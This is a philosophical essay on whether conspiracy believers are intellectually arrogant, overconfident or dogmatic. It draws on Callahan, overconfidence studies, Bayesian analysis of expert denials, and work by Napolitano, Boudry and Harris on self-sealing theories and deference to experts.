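In *Stubborn Fools and the Arrogantly Open-minded*, Callahan (2025) uses the name "Hold Fast" for the idea that intellectual arrogance consists in being too confident in one's beliefs or too resistant to giving them up. She concedes that nobody has defended exactly this view, but she finds it in the background of work in philosophy and psychology. Some philosophers suggest that people who keep their view when an equally well-placed person disagrees are being dogmatic or immodest. Psychologists measure intellectual humility with questionnaires that are mostly about people's willingness to revise their opinions.

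Callahan's character Bob announces at Thanksgiving dinner that Donald Trump's border wall would have cost each American three cents, and when his nieces and nephews give him reasons to doubt it, he dismisses them as idiots. Bob is both stubborn and arrogant, which makes a link between the two plausible. But Callahan argues that one often occurs without the other, and she describes several people who are stubborn without being arrogant.

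Callahan describes three cases of resistance to contrary evidence. Jim is sure that the roulette wheel will come up black because it has not done so for a long time, and he remains just as sure after someone explains that earlier spins don't affect the next one. He may be drunk, tired or unable to follow the explanation. Saf cares a great deal about believing truths and hardly at all about avoiding errors, so Saf believes almost everything and is rarely troubled by contrary evidence. The third case is Callahan herself, who would be slow to accept evidence that her friend Madeline was stealing from the grocery store because she would struggle to think badly of her.

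The last group have deliberately closed a question. Someone who has thought hard about a matter may decide to treat it as settled because constantly reopening it would take time she could spend better. Callahan counts many religious believers in this group. A woman who once committed herself to belief in God may dismiss routine objections because she thinks only something extraordinary should make her reconsider that commitment.

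Callahan argues that stubborn people need not be arrogant, in reply to the objection that they all treat other people's opinions as worthless. She compares two Christians who both know that many intelligent people reject Christianity. One finds the problem dizzying and avoids thinking about it, while the other decides that all the apparently intelligent dissenters are idiots or villains. Neither changes her mind, but only the second looks down on anyone. Callahan accepts that some stubborn people may be selfish, because they put friendship or peace of mind ahead of the evidence. She compares this fault to the greed of a man who eats a whole cake, which doesn't require him to think he is a great man.

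Each of these people could easily believe a conspiracy theory. Jim's counterpart cannot follow an engineer's account of why the towers fell. A woman whose brother runs a conspiracy channel may be unable to think of him as a crank, and a father who made up his mind about vaccines ten years ago may not want to reconsider the question. All three would keep their beliefs after an expert corrected them, but it would be a mistake to call them arrogant. Callahan's cases show only that such people are possible, not how many real believers are like Jim and how many are like Bob. But they do show that refusing to change one's mind is not enough to make someone arrogant, so an observer has to find out why the person refuses.

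### Arrogant people who change their minds

Callahan also describes people who are arrogant because of how readily they change their minds. Sam has believed since childhood that fluoride is good for teeth, without thinking much about it. She follows some clickbait to obscure Reddit threads, which persuade her that fluoride is useless and that the government promotes it for a sinister purpose. She gives up her old belief at once because she trusts her own research and likes that the new belief marks her as special. Gio, from a non-religious family, becomes a Christian at college because he wants to stand out on a secular campus. He is soon defending his new faith, confident that he has seen through what his family taught him.

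Sam and Gio may well become stubborn about their new beliefs, and a defender of Hold Fast could say that this stubbornness is what makes them arrogant. In reply, Callahan imagines a second Sam, who learned as a child that fluoride is a government plot and has always regarded the matter as closed, and a second Gio, who grew up as a Christian and cannot imagine living otherwise. The second pair hold the same beliefs just as firmly, but they do not seem arrogant in the same way because they came to those beliefs differently.

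In Callahan's own account, arrogance is a kind of distraction. Intellectually humble people can attend to a question because thoughts about their own standing seldom get in the way. A proud person at a lecture may be too busy composing a brilliant question to listen. An arrogant person is distracted in this way and also has an inflated view of their own merits. Callahan calls a view inflated when it is higher than the person's evidence supports, so someone whom others have misled about his talents may overrate himself innocently.

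This account explains both Bob and Sam. Being wrong threatens an arrogant person's standing, especially when he worked out the belief himself or when the mistake would show that he reasoned badly. Bob has put his name to his theory about the wall, so if it looks stupid, he does too. Sam absorbed her belief about fluoride as a child, so giving it up hardly threatens her standing. It even gives her a chance to gain status, because she can regard the new belief as her own discovery and herself as one of the few who know the truth. She can also believe she has beaten a powerful deceiver, which makes her success more impressive, at least to her.

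If Callahan is right, arrogance could help explain why some people take up conspiracy theories as well as why they keep them, since a belief that Sam regards as her own discovery will be harder to give up than the one it replaced. However, Sam, like Oliver, is fictional. Callahan cites studies linking conspiracy belief to narcissism and a wish to be unique, but she warns against relying on any one of them. She also says that not everyone who insists on doing their own research is arrogant, since some do it out of fear or because they want to understand the subject. In *Do Your Own Research (?)* (2026), psychologists used a perceptual task unrelated to politics to test whether people drawn to conspiracy theories prefer first-hand evidence to other people's testimony, and found only a weak link.

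### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists distinguish three kinds of overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one actually did. Overplacement is thinking that one ranked higher among other people than one actually did. Overprecision is being too sure that one knows the truth.

Suppose Anna and 99 other people take a 20-question quiz. Anna answers 10 questions correctly but thinks she answered 14, so she overestimates her score by 4. She thinks she came 20th but she came 60th, so she overplaces herself by 40 places. The organisers also ask her for a range that she is 90% sure contains her score, and she says 13 to 15. The range misses her true score, but one miss is weak evidence of overprecision, because even a perfectly calibrated person's 90% ranges miss one time in ten. If her ranges missed on six of ten quizzes, she would clearly be overprecise.

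People can be overconfident about how they compare with others without overestimating their own performance. For example, Ben answers 18 questions correctly on an easy quiz. He thinks he got 17 right and that the average score was 14, when it was really 19. He slightly underestimates his own score, but believes he is three points above average when he is one point below it.

Overplacement is the closest of the three to arrogance because it involves comparing oneself with other people. But the best-known studies of overconfidence and conspiracy belief measure overestimation. Anna's estimate that she answered 14 questions correctly shows that she thinks too highly of her work, but not what she thinks of anyone else.

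### Overconfidence among conspiracy believers

The main evidence comes from *Overconfidently conspiratorial* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand, 2025), which reports eight studies with 4,181 American adults. Participants took tests of numeracy and perception, estimated how well they had done, and said which conspiracy theories they believed. People who believed conspiracy theories consistently overestimated their performance. The link was strongest for the most fringe theories, and it remained when the researchers controlled for actual performance, analytic thinking, narcissism and the need to feel unique.

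Ordinary tests are flawed measures of overconfidence because people who do badly have more room to overestimate themselves. Someone who answers every question correctly, for example, cannot overestimate their score. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, therefore devised a test in which skill matters very little. Participants see ten scrambled images, each for a fraction of a second, and choose between two descriptions, such as "chimpanzee" and "baseball player". They then say how many they got right beyond what chance would give them. In one study, 302 participants averaged 5.93 correct answers out of 10, where guessing would give 5, but their estimates averaged 6.79. Those who gave high estimates had not done better than those who gave low ones.

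The same 302 people rated how likely twelve conspiracy theories were to be true. Estimated scores on the image test correlated with conspiracy belief at 0.34 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so they account for a little over a tenth of the differences between people in belief. Overconfidence correlated with belief at only 0.13 on a numeracy test, and at 0.18 on a test of reflection, whose questions have tempting wrong answers.

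The scores behind these two smaller figures are rather unflattering to believers, but they don't suggest arrogance. People who believed more conspiracy theories did worse on the numeracy test (a correlation of −0.24) and estimated slightly lower scores for themselves, though that second link was too weak to rule out chance. On the reflection test, they did worse still (−0.32) and also rated themselves lower (−0.16). Their self-ratings were lower than other people's, but not by as much as their results warranted. Believers gave themselves higher marks only on the image test.

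Overconfidence was also only modestly correlated across the three tests, with coefficients from 0.14 to 0.32 depending on the pair of tests and how the researchers scored the image test.

Other researchers have found similar links with different tests. In *Exploring Meta-Reasoning Propositional Confidence in Conspiratorial Beliefs and Socio-Cognitive Polarization*, participants judged whether word puzzles had a solution before trying to solve them. Those who more readily judged unsolvable puzzles solvable also tended to believe more conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Binnendyk and Pennycook also cite a 2022 paper by Nicholas Light and colleagues on opposition to the scientific consensus on issues such as vaccines and genetically modified food. Light and colleagues compared how much people thought they knew with how well they answered factual questions. The strongest opponents of the consensus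 scored lowest on the factual questions and thought they knew the most. This pattern is closer to Oliver's than a high estimate on an image test, because it concerns the subject on which people reject the experts. But people can reject a scientific consensus without believing in a conspiracy.

It is also unclear whether overconfidence is linked to conspiracies in particular. The journalist Eric Dolan (2025), in *Conspiracy believers tend to overrate their cognitive abilities*, reports that Pennycook and colleagues found no link between overconfidence and belief in conspiracies that really happened, such as government surveillance of civil rights leaders. On the minimal definition, people who believe in that surveillance believe a conspiracy theory too. Overconfidence may therefore lead people to believe false things in general, including false conspiracy theories. *Are conspiracy beliefs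 a sign of flawed cognition?* raises a similar worry that research relying on unsupported claims cannot separate what draws people to conspiracies from what makes them believe falsehoods. The image test results fit this suspicion. High estimates were associated with finding randomly generated sentences profound just as strongly as with conspiracy belief, and also with being worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

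### Thinking that most people agree

Pennycook and colleagues also asked participants how many other people shared their views. A majority of participants accepted the conspiracy theory only 12% of the time, but its believers thought they were in the majority 93% of the time. Pennycook said in a talk, also titled *Overconfidently Conspiratorial*, that the 12% covers 150 questions, so about 18 had majority support. Some press reports misread the 12% as the share of participants who believed the typical theory.

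Slashdot's *Conspiracy theorists don't realize they're on the fringe* repeats an example in which 8% of participants believed that the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School was a false flag operation, staged to put the blame elsewhere. Those who believed this thought that 61% of people agreed with them.

Guesswork may explain part of this gap. Someone with no idea how many people share a belief might guess half, which is a sixfold overestimate if 8% hold it. Guesswork is a weaker explanation for why believers put themselves in the majority 93% of the time. They may also have generalised from the people they talk to, but they greatly overestimated agreement even among supporters of the opposing political party, who are presumably not the people they talk to most. The most overconfident believers overestimated agreement the most.

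These results fit poorly with the idea that people adopt conspiracy theories to feel special. Sam enjoys holding a belief that sets her apart, but most believers in these studies thought their views were widely shared. Pennycook told Dolan that the results go against the common view that conspiracy theorists know their beliefs are unusual and enjoy it. Callahan could reply that Sam need only feel superior to the authorities. Someone who thinks most ordinary people have seen through the official account can still be proud of having outwitted the government.

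Arrogant people may also overestimate how many others agree with them. Tanesini lists this tendency among the marks of people with defensive self-esteem, citing research from 2005. People who think their opinion must be right may assume that any sensible person shares it. The false sense of consensus therefore does not settle whether conspiracy believers are arrogant, but it does suggest that many of them do not know the majority's opinion and so have not dismissed it.

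All the participants came from online survey platforms. Dolan points out that people who deeply distrust institutions may avoid university research, so the studies may have missed the most committed believers. Those believers might be even more overconfident. They might also know that most people disagree with them, since they are the ones who argue about it.

### A lasting trait or a passing misjudgement

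Overconfidence can explain conspiracy belief as a vice only if it is part of a person's character, and Cassam thinks that most character vices have to show up consistently in different parts of a person's life. Psychologists disagree about whether overconfidence does. Li, Hale and Moore (2025), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, asked 381 baseball fans to predict the results of games, solve visual puzzles and guess people's weights from photographs. People who overestimated themselves on one task were only slightly more likely to do so on another, with an average correlation of 0.12. The correlation for overplacement, which is overrating oneself relative to others, was 0.10. Overprecision, which is being too certain of one's judgments, was much more consistent, at 0.68, but when the researchers measured certainty about a single task in several ways, the results hardly agreed.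 They conclude that overconfidence is not quite as consistent as a personality trait should be.

By contrast, *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2026) finds that all three kinds of overconfidence share a common core, which is stable over short and long periods and correlates with narcissism.

The two results may be compatible, because overconfidence could be a real but weak tendency that is visible only across many tasks. Suppose that overestimation on any two tasks correlates at 0.12. One task would then reveal very little about a person's general tendency to overestimate, but an average over many tasks would reveal more, because chance influences on each task tend to cancel out. By the standard formula for the reliability of an average, ten such tasks would have a combined reliability of about 0.58, where 1 is perfect. A tendency this weak might account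 for some of the differences between large groups of believers and non-believers, but it would be a poor basis for judging any individual.

Even if overconfidence is a stable trait, it might not cause conspiracy belief. *Nobody Knows Better* (2026) reports three studies. The researchers first found that people who were overconfident about their general knowledge, or their knowledge of climate change, were more likely to believe conspiracy theories about climate change. They then manipulated overconfidence in an experiment on COVID-19 and found no evidence that this affected belief in conspiracy theories. Showing people a conspiracy theory about the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein did not make them more overconfident either. An unplanned analysis suggested that conspiracy theories may be more persuasive to overconfident people, but such analyses often turn up patterns that later studies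 fail to find.

The failed experiment is evidence against the simplest explanation, that becoming overconfident leads directly to believing conspiracy theories. There could still be a slower effect, because a brief manipulation may do little to change an attitude that someone has had for years. The experiment also concerns how people form such beliefs, whereas a vice explanation is mainly about why they keep them after correction. To study that, researchers would have to measure people's overconfidence, correct their beliefs, and see whether the overconfident ones changed their minds less.

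### Arrogance or miscalibration

Pennycook and colleagues found that the link between conspiracy belief and overconfidence remained when they controlled for narcissism. This does not by itself show that the overconfidence was plain miscalibration rather than arrogance.

Narcissism is not the same as arrogance. Binnendyk and Pennycook measured narcissism by asking people which of two statements fitted them better, for instance that they are more capable than others or that they have much to learn from others. If Tanesini is right that some arrogant people sincerely deny feeling superior, a questionnaire like this will miss them. In that study, the correlation between narcissism and estimates on the image test was only 0.16.

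Second, arrogance could affect belief through overconfidence. Arrogance might lead people to overrate their own judgement, which might then make them trust weak arguments. In that case, the more overconfident among equally arrogant people would still believe more conspiracy theories. Controlling for arrogance would therefore not remove the link between overconfidence and belief, even though arrogance had caused the overconfidence.

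The studies do not show that believers are arrogant. On Callahan's account, arrogance requires an inflated view of one's own merits and a distracting concern with one's status. A high estimate of one's performance on an impossible test is some evidence of an inflated view, but not of a concern with status, and Jim, who is merely confused, might give the same estimate. On Tiberius and Walker's account, it also matters whether the person expects special treatment, which the overconfidence tests do not measure.

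Showing people their real scores would be one way to tell overconfidence from arrogance. Binnendyk and Pennycook cite research in which regular feedback made forecasters less overconfident, and weather forecasters, who soon learn whether it rained, are very well calibrated. Someone who has only misjudged his ability should lower his estimate after seeing his score, whereas an arrogant person has more reason to call the test unfair or disparage whoever marked it. Believers in conspiracy theories rarely get such feedback. Nobody who believes that the government faked the Sandy Hook shooting is ever graded on that belief, so an ordinary misjudgement could last for years even in someone who isn't arrogant.

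Callahan's account suggests a sharper test. Researchers could give believers the same evidence against a theory in three versions. They could tell them that believers had reasoned badly, that anyone who had seen the same videos would have made the same mistake, or that only unusually perceptive people notice how the theory's promoters mislead their audience. A believer like Jim should respond similarly to all three, because he is not thinking about his status. An arrogant believer should resist the first, accept the second more easily, and be most willing to change his mind when given the third.

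## Dogmatism and beliefs that absorb their own refutation

A believer can be dogmatic without being arrogant or overconfident. Dogmatism is an unwillingness to take seriously the evidence and alternatives that bear on what one already believes. Closed-mindedness is broader, because people can be closed-minded about questions on which they have no view yet. Battaly's *Can Closed-mindedness be an Intellectual Virtue?* defines it as an unwillingness or inability to engage seriously with relevant intellectual options. An investigator who has just arrived at a plane crash and refuses to consider sabotage is closed-minded. He becomes dogmatic if he settles on engine failure and then refuses to look at evidence against it.

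Observers can easily mistake firm belief for dogmatism because they usually see a person reject only one correction. A chemist who gets one result that contradicts the accepted formula for water will rightly suspect a dirty test tube. If a dozen laboratories got the same result, she would start to doubt the formula, whereas a dogmatist would explain away the twelfth result as easily as the first. People who are simply mistaken, such as a traveller with the wrong timetable, need only one good correction.

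Battaly's definition covers only *relevant* options, so a geographer who throws away a flat-Earth pamphlet unread need not be closed-minded. But Oliver would say the engineers' reports are irrelevant too. Battaly also argues that closed-mindedness is a virtue in an epistemically hostile environment. A villager whose only radio station broadcasts propaganda may do best to stop listening, even though he will miss an occasional truth. Conspiracy theorists often believe they live in such an environment, and whether their refusal to listen is a vice depends partly on whether they are right about that.

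### When ignoring evidence is reasonable

By 1972 the philosopher Saul Kripke had devised an argument that seems to show that people ought to be dogmatic about anything they know. Suppose Maria knows that her car is in the car park. Then it is true that the car is there, and any evidence against a truth is misleading. Maria can therefore infer that any evidence against her belief is misleading, and people should not change their minds because of evidence they know to be misleading. By this reasoning, Maria should ignore a call from a towing company, and even the empty space where she left the car.

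Gilbert Harman, who published the puzzle in 1973, thought the mistake was to forget that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Maria knew where her car was until the company called. She no longer knows, so she cannot use that knowledge to dismiss what the company told her. Other philosophers reject an earlier step in the argument, that knowing where the car is puts Maria in a position to know that any contrary evidence she might meet would be misleading.

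Harman's answer does not obviously cover people who plan ahead. While Maria still knows where her car is, she could decide not to answer the telephone, so that no misleading evidence can undermine her true belief. But this policy would protect a false belief just as well. Oliver thinks he knows that explosives brought down the towers, and if he reasoned like Maria, he would avoid engineering reports altogether. Kripke's argument could apply only to people who do know, and Oliver cannot use it to show that he is one of them.

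Ignoring an argument is sometimes reasonable. A few lines of algebra can appear to prove that 1 equals 2, and a pupil who cannot find the hidden division by zero should still refuse to believe the conclusion. The philosopher Jeremy Fantl thinks that this situation is common. He argues that people who know a conclusion is false need not become less confident that it is false merely because each step of an argument for it looks compelling and they cannot find the flaw.

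Someone who watches a persuasive film about controlled demolition is in much the same position as the pupil, provided he has good reason to trust the engineers who reject its claims. He can switch the film off without being dogmatic, but he would be dogmatic if he kept dismissing such films after the engineers had begun to change their minds.

### Evidence that the conspirators would fake

Oliver treats the engineers' rebuttals as signs of the plot. This makes his belief self-sealing, meaning that he counts evidence against it as neutral or even as support.

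Keeley pointed out in 1999 that there is a legitimate reason why conspiracy theories can easily explain away contrary evidence. Conspirators, unlike the planets astronomers study, hide evidence and plant false clues. He argued that expecting misleading data is not ad hoc, or assumed only to save the theory, when the theory itself implies that somebody is producing it. He added that if investigators had rigidly dropped any theory that met contrary evidence, they might have abandoned the Watergate story too early.

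Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* helps to separate two roles a conspiracy can play in a theory. It can explain the event, as when government agents allegedly blew up the towers. It can also explain away contrary evidence, as when the same agents allegedly doctored the reports on the debris, and self-sealing depends on this second role. The theory about Brutus and Cassius needs a conspiracy only to explain the event, since they made no secret of the murder.

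In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, Napolitano (2021) reserves "conspiracy theory" for a self-sealing belief, in which the believer uses the supposed conspiracy to dismiss any contrary evidence he might meet in normal circumstances. These exclude exotic sources of evidence such as time travel or an all-knowing oracle. Conspiracy theories are therefore irrational by definition. Suppose a man thinks that acupuncture cures most diseases and that drug companies hide the proof. If he would lose confidence when acupuncture failed to cure his flu, he does not hold a conspiracy theory in her sense. Someone else with the same view would hold one if he used the supposed cover-up to dismiss all such evidence.

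In *Conspiracy Theories are Not Beliefs*, Duetz (2022) objects that this definition describes what is wrong with certain believers but does not define conspiracy theories themselves. That is hardly a drawback here, because the question of intellectual vice is about believers.

Napolitano argues that nobody can rationally hold a self-sealing belief in a conspiracy. Evidence leaves a rational person's confidence unchanged only if she is already certain, or if the evidence is just as likely whether or not the conspiracy is real. Nobody can rationally be certain of a secret plot, and the second condition can hold for all contrary evidence only if the theory is extremely vague. The claim that *somebody* was behind 9/11 and is hiding the truth fits any discovery, but it predicts nothing and amounts to little more than disbelief in the official account. The claim that officials planted nano-thermite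 in the steel beams does make predictions, so if investigators find too little residue, the believer must either lose confidence or alter the theory to fit.

Her example of Anna, who believes that vaccines cause autism and that drug companies are hiding this, shows when a belief starts to seal itself against refutation. Anna may reasonably discount what doctors tell her if she already had independent reasons to mistrust them. But if she had no complaint against a particular doctor until he contradicted her, and only then decided that the companies had bought him, she is dismissing him because she believes in the plot, not because she has evidence against him.

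Napolitano admits that only empirical research could show how many believers are like the second Anna. Her main evidence, the common frustration of arguing with conspiracy theorists, is weak because people on both sides of most arguments find each other immovable. Believers can also have specific grounds for suspecting a cover-up. For example, the pathologist who led President Kennedy's autopsy burned his original notes. Someone who distrusts the surviving version for that reason is responding to evidence, even if the burned notes contained nothing incriminating.

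### What a denial is worth

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, shows how much an expert denial should change a believer's mind. Let C be the claim that there was a conspiracy and D the fact that experts deny it. The rule is:

P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) / P(D)

P(C) is the believer's confidence in the conspiracy before hearing the denial, and P(C | D) is what it should be afterwards. P(D | C) is the probability that experts would deny the conspiracy if it were real. P(D) is the overall probability of a denial, whether or not the conspiracy is real.

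Suppose a woman gives the conspiracy a probability of 0.1. She thinks that experts would deny it with probability 0.95 if it were real, because the plotters would control them, and with probability 0.99 if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a real conspiracy. Experts would deny the conspiracy in 95 of those 100 cases and in 891 of the other 900. Real conspiracies would therefore make up 95 of the 986 denials, so Bayes' rule requires her to lower her confidence only slightly, from 0.1 to about 0.096.

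Now suppose she thinks the experts are honest and would deny a real conspiracy only by mistake, with probability 0.2. Real conspiracies then account for 20 of 911 denials, and her confidence should fall to about 0.022. The same denial therefore gives strong evidence to someone who trusts the experts but almost none to someone who doesn't.

A denial can even raise her confidence. She may think that innocent experts would deny such a rumour only half the time, because they often wouldn't bother to answer it. If guilty experts would still deny it with probability 0.95, then 95 of 545 denials come from real conspiracies, and her confidence should rise from 0.1 to about 0.17.

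Napolitano finds it hard to see how evidence that seems to count against a conspiracy could ever support it. She is right about denials if experts nearly always deny false rumours, since a conspiracy could not then make denials much more common. In that case, the believer is wrong to estimate that innocent experts stay silent half the time, and a few examples of experts answering baseless rumours should correct that estimate. A believer who dismissed those examples too would be harder to excuse.

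The same rule distinguishes firmness from dogmatism. Suppose the chemist gives the accepted formula for water a probability of 0.999 and then meets evidence that is ten times as likely if the formula is wrong. Her confidence should fall only to about 0.99. Two more pieces of evidence, equally strong and independent of the first, should bring it down to about 0.5, but a dogmatist would still be at 0.999.

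### The price of a larger plot

Oliver can explain away the engineers' denial by supposing that they belong to the plot. But a plot that includes the engineers is less probable than a plot that may or may not include them. Suppose again that the probability of a conspiracy is 0.1, and that conspirators would have a one-in-five chance of controlling the engineers' institute. The probability of a plot that controls the institute is then 0.02. If a safety regulator agrees with the engineers and Oliver adds it to the plot, again with a one-in-five chance, the probability drops to 0.004. Adding a university laboratory in the same way lowers it to 0.0008.

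This enlarged plot explains all three denials almost as well as the official account does, so the denials barely count against it, but it was very improbable to begin with. Oliver's confidence should fall even if he leaves open which bodies the plotters control. If honest bodies would deny a real plot with probability 0.2 and controlled ones with probability 0.95, his confidence that there is any conspiracy at all should fall to about 0.038 after one denial, 0.014 after two and 0.005 after three. If he keeps adding conspirators and stays as confident as he was at the start, he is no longer following the evidence, however reasonable each addition seems.

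These figures hold only if controlling one body makes it no easier to control the next. If all three answered to the same ministry, plotters who controlled one might have a 0.8 chance of controlling each of the others. The large plot would then have a probability of about 0.013, about sixteen times higher. Enlarging a plot therefore lowers its probability much less when the institutions depend on one another than when they are independent.

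The philosopher Steve Clarke made a related charge in 2002, using Imre Lakatos's idea of a degenerating research programme. Researchers can protect the core of a theory from contrary evidence by changing their other assumptions, and this can be good science. When nineteenth-century astronomers saw that Uranus did not move as Newton's theory required, they supposed that an unseen planet was pulling it, calculated where to look, and found Neptune. A programme degenerates when its changes only accommodate contrary evidence and lead to no successful new predictions. Adding the regulator to the 9/11 plot, for example, yields no new prediction that anyone could check.

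Clarke's critics complain that he gives no way to tell exactly when a programme has become degenerate. The complaint is fair, and it applies to Lakatos too. Without a clear threshold, it is hard to judge a long investigation partway through, but this does little to defend a theory that has gone decades without a successful prediction. Clarke blames a theory's defenders rather than the theory, since they can make any theory self-sealing.

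Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, thinks the problem goes beyond individual believers. He starts from the philosopher David Lewis's idea that a single event usually leaves many separate traces, any few of which are enough to reveal it. A burglar who wipes away his fingerprints may still leave footprints. A plot that involves many people over weeks or months, such as preparing a skyscraper for demolition, leaves far more traces. The longer investigators search without finding anything, the less likely it is that the plot happened. Believers can reply that the investigators are in on it, but that makes the plot larger, and a larger plot should have left still more traces. Boudry concludes that a theory is unfounded once its defenders need preternaturally clever and powerful conspirators to save it. He thinks almost every popular belief that people call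 a conspiracy theory has reached this point.

Boudry's argument allows for suspicion early on, when nobody has yet looked for the evidence, and it is weaker in dictatorships, where officials can silence witnesses. A more serious problem, as Boudry acknowledges, is that historians know only about the conspiracies that came to light. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, argues that the common claim that large conspiracies tend to fail is poorly supported. This weakens any general statistic about secrecy. The objection applies less to the case against controlled demolition, which is based on the work that this particular plot would have required.

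Boudry also describes a recipe that can produce a conspiracy theory about any event. The theorist treats the official account as a cover story, collects its loose ends, names somebody who benefited, and counts missing evidence as proof of a thorough cover-up. The recipe works even on Watergate, which some people believe Nixon's enemies staged to remove him.

Boudry infers that the existence of a conspiracy theory about an event is almost no evidence of whether there was a conspiracy. If such theories appear after 99% of events that involve a hidden plot and 95% of those that do not, hearing one should raise the probability of a plot from 0.1 to only about 0.104. That justifies giving little weight to the latest rumour about a staged shooting, but it does not show that the rumour is false, which depends on how improbable such plots were before the rumour appeared.

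The recipe also produces rival theories about the same event. In a 2013 Gallup poll, 61% of Americans said that Lee Harvey Oswald did not act alone in killing President Kennedy, but they disagreed about who else was responsible, with 13% naming the Mafia, 13% the federal government and 7% the CIA. Boudry treats this kind of disagreement as indirect evidence that something is wrong, because evidence of real plots tends to converge on the same culprits. The poll supports this only weakly, because most respondents had presumably not investigated the case, and people also disagree about who committed real, unsolved murders.

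Boudry calls his view a moderate generalism because he thinks that popular unofficial conspiracy theories share enough defects to deserve suspicion before anyone examines them. A year later, Boudry and Napolitano wrote that they had come to doubt this understanding of generalism. Generalists and particularists are also fairly close. According to Boudry, particularists such as Dentith (2022) now accept that some groups of conspiracy theories deserve general suspicion, though they urge caution. Even when a theory deserves suspicion, its believers may not be at fault. Boudry allows that somebody who has heard for years that the government stages terrorist attacks may be reasoning sensibly when he suspects the next one.

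### Three charges against conspiracy theorising

Harris (2018), in *What's Epistemically Wrong with Conspiracy Theorising?*, agrees with Keeley that resistance to contrary evidence is not enough to condemn conspiracy theories, since scientific theories resist it too. Harris instead accuses conspiracy theorists of three other errors. Hagen replies that these charges, like the older ones, do little to discredit conspiracy theorising as such and give no reason to dismiss a particular theory without looking at its evidence.

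Harris charges that conspiracy theorists reject official accounts because those accounts make some detail unlikely. This is a fallacy, because an event refutes an account that rules it out, but not one that merely makes it improbable. Smith is unlikely to win a fair lottery, but Smith's winning does not show that the lottery was rigged. Likewise, if a hijacker's passport turned up intact in the street after a crash, this would be surprising on the official account, but it would count in favour of a plot only if a plot made it less surprising.

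Conspiracy theorists can avoid this fallacy by arguing that plotters would want investigators to find the passport, whereas a passport would rarely survive by chance. That form of argument is legitimate, so Hagen is right that the fallacy is not inherent in conspiracy theorising. Theorists must still take into account how improbable the plot was before anyone found the passport, and how many other odd details they would have seized on if it had burned.

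Harris also criticises conspiracy theorists for working hard to uncover the truth while putting little effort into examining their own capacity for bias. Oliver scrutinises the engineers' motives but never asks what he gets out of being an expert on 9/11. But most people examine their opponents' motives more closely than their own. The criticism singles out conspiracy theorists only if they do this more than others, and Harris would need evidence of how people on both sides behave to show that.

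The remaining charge is that believers' distrust undermines their own theories. Someone who thinks that newspapers, universities and government agencies all lie has few sources left to support his own theory. His case for a demolition may rest on television footage and official documents that he elsewhere calls fakes. Harris's point is strongest against people whose distrust is sweeping.

Selective distrust is easier to defend. Historians often believe an official who admits something embarrassing but doubt him when he denies it, because the admission goes against his interests. A believer can answer Harris by applying that rule consistently, but not by trusting whichever documents support the plot. That would make him like the second Anna, who found fault with a doctor only after he disagreed with her.

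### How often believers change their minds

If most believers were completely closed to counterevidence, hardly anyone would ever give up a conspiracy theory. Opinion polls usually cannot show whether people do, because they sample different people each time, and new believers may be replacing those who stop believing. Researchers have to survey the same people more than once to find out.

Matt Williams and colleagues did so in Australia and New Zealand, and reported in 2024 that people change their beliefs about conspiracy theories, but not often. These changes are evidence against the idea that believers never give up a conspiracy theory. Change may be rare because many believers are dogmatic, but there are several other possible explanations. Some people may have met no serious evidence against their theory during the study. Others may have heard only denials from experts they distrust,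 which by the calculation above would lower a probability of 0.1 to 0.096, a shift too small for most questionnaires to detect. People also rarely change their minds about religion or politics, so stability alone does not distinguish conspiracy believers from other people.

A study of dogmatism would have to record what evidence each person saw between surveys and how strong it was. Believers who changed their views a little after weak evidence and a lot after strong evidence would be firm or distrustful but not dogmatic. Some experiments have lowered even committed believers' confidence by giving them detailed evidence against their theories, which suggests that fewer people hold beliefs closed to evidence than the usual stories of hopeless arguments imply.

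## When rejecting experts is a fault and when it is not

Much of the evidence that believers dismiss is expert testimony. Few believers, and few of their critics, could check a calculation about steel themselves. Whether Oliver is at fault for rejecting the engineers therefore depends on when lay people should believe experts and how they can tell who the experts are.

### How much an expert's word should count

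Deference means believing something because an expert says so, without judging the evidence oneself. Everybody relies on it. C. A. J. Coady, a philosopher of testimony, remarked that many of us have never seen a baby born or examined the circulation of the blood. Neil Levy adds in *Do your own research!* (2022) that expertise is narrower than outsiders suppose. A historian who knows the farms and markets of Renaissance Italy may be unable to judge a claim about intellectual life in its cities, and so have to take a colleague's word for it. A layman therefore has little prospect of working out for himself why a skyscraper fell.

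Philosophers disagree about what entitles people to this trust. David Hume thought we learn from experience that other people's reports are usually true. Coady objected that nobody has checked nearly enough reports to learn this. Tyler Burge holds that people may accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Both Hume's view and Burge's allow for justified distrust, because someone whom officials have often deceived has both the experience and a strong reason to doubt them. But neither view excuses Oliver for rejecting what structural engineers tell him if they have never misled him and he has safely crossed their bridges all his life.

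Linda Zagzebski argues that an authority's word should replace a lay person's other reasons rather than be added to them. She calls this preemption and supports it with experiments in which rats outperform people. Suppose a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on about 75% of trials, which makes them right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). They would do better to choose green every time, and Zagzebski thinks lay people would likewise do better to always follow the expert.

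Tsapos (2024), in *Should we worry about conspiracy theorists rejecting experts?*, replies that the rat is predicting a light, while a lay person is responding to someone's opinion. She cites George Masterton and Erik Olsson, who showed that the right response depends on what the expert's statement expresses. If a technician reports the objective chance that a roulette wheel will stop on red, the listener should adopt the figure. If the statement expresses the expert's own confidence, the listener should treat it as evidence and update his belief. Tsapos also cites Jennifer Lackey's objection that preemption would justify believing an otherwise reliable pastor who teaches that women are inherently inferior to men. His parishioners have plenty of evidence against this from their own lives, but under preemption they should ignore it.

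On both views, a listener should do nearly the same thing when the expert knows far more. Suppose an engineer answers questions about collapsing buildings correctly 95% of the time and a layman 60% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and two possible answers seemed equally likely beforehand. The probability that the engineer is right and the layman wrong is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38, and the probability that the layman is right and the engineer wrong is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, so the engineer is right in about 93% of their disagreements. Even a layman who treats his own opinion as one input among others should therefore side with her.

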